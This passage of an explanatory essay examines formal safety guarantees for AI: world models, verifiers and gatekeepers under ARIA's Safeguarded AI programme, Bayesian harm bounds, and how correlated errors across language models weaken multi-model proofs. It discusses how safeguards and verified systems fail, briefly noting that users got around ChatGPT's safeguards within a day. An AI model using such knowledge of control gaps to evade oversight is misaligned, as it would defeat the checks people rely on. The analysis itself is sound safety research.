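That proof is limited by what the models assume. In all of them, the system knows the exact position and speed of both aircraft, the pilot obeys the system and doesn't turn, and the only intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed without reacting. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which revisits these proofs, points out that all the models depend on the definition of the safe region. Varying the pilot's reaction time doesn't test the assumption that the intruder flies straight.

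The assumption that pilots obey the avoidance system is also important. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after air traffic control and the older avoidance system, TCAS, gave conflicting advice. A model in which the pilot always obeys the system can't represent a pilot who follows the controller instead.

Engineers can relax these assumptions, but each change requires a new proof. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, although the paper's method can derive a formula for the safe region automatically. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) removed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treated the two pilots as players in a game where the intruder may change speed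 or direction in the least helpful way. They proved that, under stated conditions, the other pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a collision. This guarantee is weaker than the original one, which was that every response that obeyed the instruction was safe. They also had to limit how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is more agile in every respect.

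## Does a safety property proved in several world models deserve more trust?

Some researchers want AI systems in general to come with the kind of proof that Jeannin and colleagues produced for ACAS X. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of proposals with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's environment. A safety specification defines which effects on that environment are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model, ideally by producing a proof. The system's outputs take effect only if they pass this check.

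Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone can't justify enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure. For example, testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

### What the proposal asks of a world model

The world model has to predict the consequences of each possible output in enough detail to apply the specification. For a system that designs DNA sequences, the model would have to relate molecular structures to disease. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for too many outcomes rather than too few.

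Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that a neural network has learned from data, and that nobody can inspect, comes near the bottom. Models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level uses no world model, because the proof covers every possible world.

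A guarantee may rest on a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. A distribution is useful when the data fit several theories, while a set is useful for modelling people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The model can include many ways a person might behave, and the verifier then has to check them all, as with the uncertainty sets engineers use.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple designed. He hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he had cancelled a planned machine-learning project because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills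 anyway.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. Her revised plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before and makes cybersecurity the first area of application. Ammann expects AI to do an increasing share of the proving, leaving people to check the specifications and assumptions. Automated proving would also make it practical to prove the same property in many world models.

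### What several proofs guarantee

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir, and the specification is that water never flows over the top of the dam. A proof in model M shows that if the reservoir behaves as M describes, the water stays below the top. On its own, the proof guarantees only that the probability of safety is at least the probability that M holds.

Rain might reach the reservoir within hours, over about a day or over several days. Three models, M₁, M₂ and M₃, describe these possibilities, and at most one of them can hold. All three also assume A, that another dam upstream never releases water without warning. An engineer gives A a probability of 0.8 and the three models probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. If she proves the system safe in all three, the proofs guarantee safety with probability

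P(M₁ or M₂ or M₃) = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

A proof in M₁ alone would have guaranteed only 0.5, so the proofs in the other two models were useful. But all three models imply A, so the probability that at least one of them holds can't exceed P(A), and they already reach that limit. A fourth model that assumes A covers only possibilities that the others already cover, so a proof in it adds nothing to the guarantee. A proof in a model that drops A can raise the guarantee even if that model is improbable. For example, if the engineer gives a probability of 0.05 to a model with unannounced releases of limited size, a proof in that model raises the guarantee from 0.8 to 0.85.

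The system may also be safe when A is false. In the original example,

P(safe) = 0.8 + 0.2 × P(safe | not A).

If the engineer thinks the system has a 60% chance of coping when A is false, her overall probability of safety is 0.92. The proofs contribute 0.8, and the remaining 0.12 has to come from something else, such as experience with similar reservoirs.

This is like Orzack and Sober's case in which one of the models is known to be true, except that here we have only a probability that one of them is. The limit resembles the ceiling on the likelihood ratio for models with a shared idealization, but it follows from logic alone and doesn't depend on how the models' results are correlated.

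Shared assumptions have already undermined real proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers compromised by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Proving the software secure in ten more models would not have helped if all ten assumed the hardware worked as intended.

Separate proofs also assume that a single model holds throughout. Rain may run off quickly when the ground is soaked and slowly when it is dry, so the real reservoir could follow M₁ in one month and M₃ in another. The engineer's figures did not account for this. Switching between models can matter a great deal, as the pair of stable models with an unstable average shows. A system that switches rapidly between those two models behaves much like their average, so a small disturbance grows, even though it would die away under either model alone.

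Under the formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a world model assigns a set of probability distributions to each combination of state and action, so a proof can cover a world that follows a different distribution from the set at every step. A proof in one broad model of this kind can deserve more trust than proofs in several narrow ones.

### When every model is false

No real reservoir follows a model's equations exactly, so a guarantee that holds only if the model is exactly true is useless. To get a useful guarantee, the engineer needs a bound on how far the world can depart from the model before the safety property fails.

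Suppose the proof establishes that, in the model, the water always stays at least 2 metres below the top of the dam. The real dam is then safe for as long as the real water level is within 2 metres of the modelled one. Let e be the largest new error that the model can make in an hour, and let L be the factor by which an existing error grows from one hour to the next. After n hours, the total error is at most

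e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With e at 5 centimetres and L at 1, errors simply add up, and the guarantee lasts 40 hours. If L is 1.1, it lasts 16 hours. If L is 0.9, perhaps because the gates respond to the measured water level, the total error never exceeds half a metre and the guarantee lasts indefinitely. How long the guarantee lasts therefore depends on L as well as on the model's hourly accuracy.

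Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a model that might fail altogether. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model will be safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. They suggest that developers verify a system's outputs for a limited period at a time, watch for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and switch to a simpler backup system if any appear.

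In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann emphasizes that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees may be correct even though it doesn't give the exact temperature. Likewise, the engineer can ask how likely the reservoir is to stay within the range of behaviour that a model allows, and this probability need not be zero.

However, error margins don't protect against a false assumption that all three models share. An unannounced release from upstream could raise the water by metres in an hour, more than the 5-centimetre error allowance in each model.

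### Bounding harm across rival theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for deciding whether to allow an action when several theories of the world remain plausible. It starts with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, and a majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, its estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

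Theories aren't equally plausible, and forbidding every action that is dangerous under some far-fetched theory would rule out almost everything. The method therefore starts with a prior probability for each theory, updates it by Bayes' theorem as data arrive, and uses only the theories that remain plausible. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

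Bengio and colleagues proved a guarantee for this rule. If the true theory has a prior probability of p and α is less than δ × p, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm among the remaining theories never falls below the true probability of harm. The proof works because data that the true theory generates rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

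Suppose there are four theories that started with equal probabilities of 25%, and the data have changed these as follows.

| Theory | Probability now | Share of running total | Probability that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 33% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 8.2% | 30% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% | 90% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 5.4% probability of harm. A guarantee that holds with 95% probability requires α below 1.25%, which keeps all four theories and gives a bound of 90%. Setting α at 5% removes theory 4 and lowers the bound to 30%, but the theorem then guarantees a probability of just under 80% that the bound is high enough.

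Their experiment had the same difficulty. In a simulated gambling game, an agent chose among ten options, and a reward above a threshold blew up the machine. There were 1,024 equally probable reward patterns, so a 95% guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of the most dangerous actions.

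The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior probability above zero. If it isn't, more data may make matters worse. Suppose it rains on half of all days and floods on one day in 1,000, independently of the rain. Theory X is right about rain but puts the daily chance of a flood at one in a million. Theory Y is right about floods but expects rain on 60% of days.

Relative entropy, a standard measure of how badly a theory predicts, is about 0.006 per day for X and 0.020 for Y. In the long run, the data therefore favour X, even though it understates the risk of flooding a thousandfold. This happens because there is far more evidence about rain than about floods.

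Suppose all the theories on the list share an assumption that has a 0.8 probability of being true. A guarantee that holds with a probability of 0.95 when the true theory is listed then holds with a probability of only 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 overall. Bengio and colleagues list the need for a complete and correct theory among their open problems, along with excessive caution and the difficulty of computing the probabilities.

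### Disagreement as a warning

Developers increasingly train neural networks as world models. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the risks, points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action appear acceptable. A network may also be most confident in situations unlike its training data, where it should not be.

A common precaution is to train several networks and compare their predictions. According to another survey, *World Models* (2026), strong disagreement is a sign that the networks are extrapolating beyond their data. The exploration method Plan2Explore steers an agent towards such situations to learn from them, while a safety system can steer it away.

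*When World Models Lie* (2026) tested this kind of caution on a robot arm working near a vase. A method called UNISafe, which treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe, had the lowest failure rate when the world model became inaccurate during use. But its networks' predictions differed so often that the robot frequently stalled and left the task unfinished. The paper's own method estimates the world model's error from the robot's observations, which let the arm back away from the vase and carry on.

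When the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, but they can also all agree and be wrong. If the training data contain no wet glass, every network may predict that the robot will grip wet glass as well as dry glass, and they may keep agreeing until the robot drops it. Climate models posed the same problem, since an error common to all of them doesn't increase the spread of their predictions.

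### Would AI-built models make different mistakes?

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as computer programs for experts to inspect. A developer could then get a world model from each of several AI systems and prove the safety property in every model. This would help most if the systems made different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different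 architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

Later studies found the same pattern in other tasks. A correlation of 0 means that errors show no tendency to rise and fall together, and 1 means that they do so perfectly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates and found correlations of about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme cases. Models from different families were no more independent than models from the same family. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that equally and positively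 correlated errors cap the effective number of AI judges, as they do for climate models.

Experiments with programs are more relevant, because a world model of this kind is itself a program written from a description. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that programs written independently by 27 programmers to the same specification often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

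Combining programs still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a smaller benefit in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one AI model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%.

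When safety is proved in every world model, only one of the models has to be right for the guarantee to hold, unlike in a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that fifteen language models voting together answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. So a developer who requires proof of safety in every model may benefit from using a group of models even if the majority is often wrong.

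The remaining 1.6% is far more than would be expected if the models' errors were independent. If fifteen models each got half the questions wrong independently, they would all be wrong on only about one question in 33,000. World models are also harder to cover than multiple-choice questions, which have only a few possible answers. And if an ambiguous description misleads every AI system in the same way, the misreading becomes a shared assumption, and the limit described above applies to proofs in all the resulting models.

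### Can anyone build a good enough model?

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that some proposals for guaranteed safety would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that a DNA synthesis machine doesn't need a model of human biology. A safety board could approve a list of sequences, and engineers would only have to prove that the machine can't make anything else. This makes the proof feasible, but it doesn't protect against harmful sequences that the board approves by mistake.

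Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro answered that physicists know the laws behind everyday events and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. Other readers doubted that this would be enough. One pointed out that programmers can prove a program has no security holes of a certain type. Proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in another database is much harder, because the world model would have to include that database and everything else the program might affect.

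Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is useful, but it doesn't make them true. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately. This is less convincing, because an arsonist needs to know only one way to burn down a building, while a proof that it can't burn down has to cover every way.

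A model that allows for more possibilities is more likely to include what happens, but it makes safety harder to prove. If pedestrians in the model may step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car may be provably safe only at walking pace. A commenter on Ammann's article asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. He supported monitoring systems while they run, but thought monitoring would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful when the guarantee is conditional, because it can check whether the condition still holds. An upstream gauge could detect an unannounced release before the water reached the reservoir, but it would help only if somebody had thought to install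 it and the warning left enough time to open the gates.

The two sides disagree less about systems that people have designed. Hatfield-Dodds thinks formal methods suit closed, well-understood domains, and he welcomes verified software, though he doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety. ARIA's decision to begin with cybersecurity fits this view, since engineers can describe a firewall far more completely than they can describe the people who rely on it.
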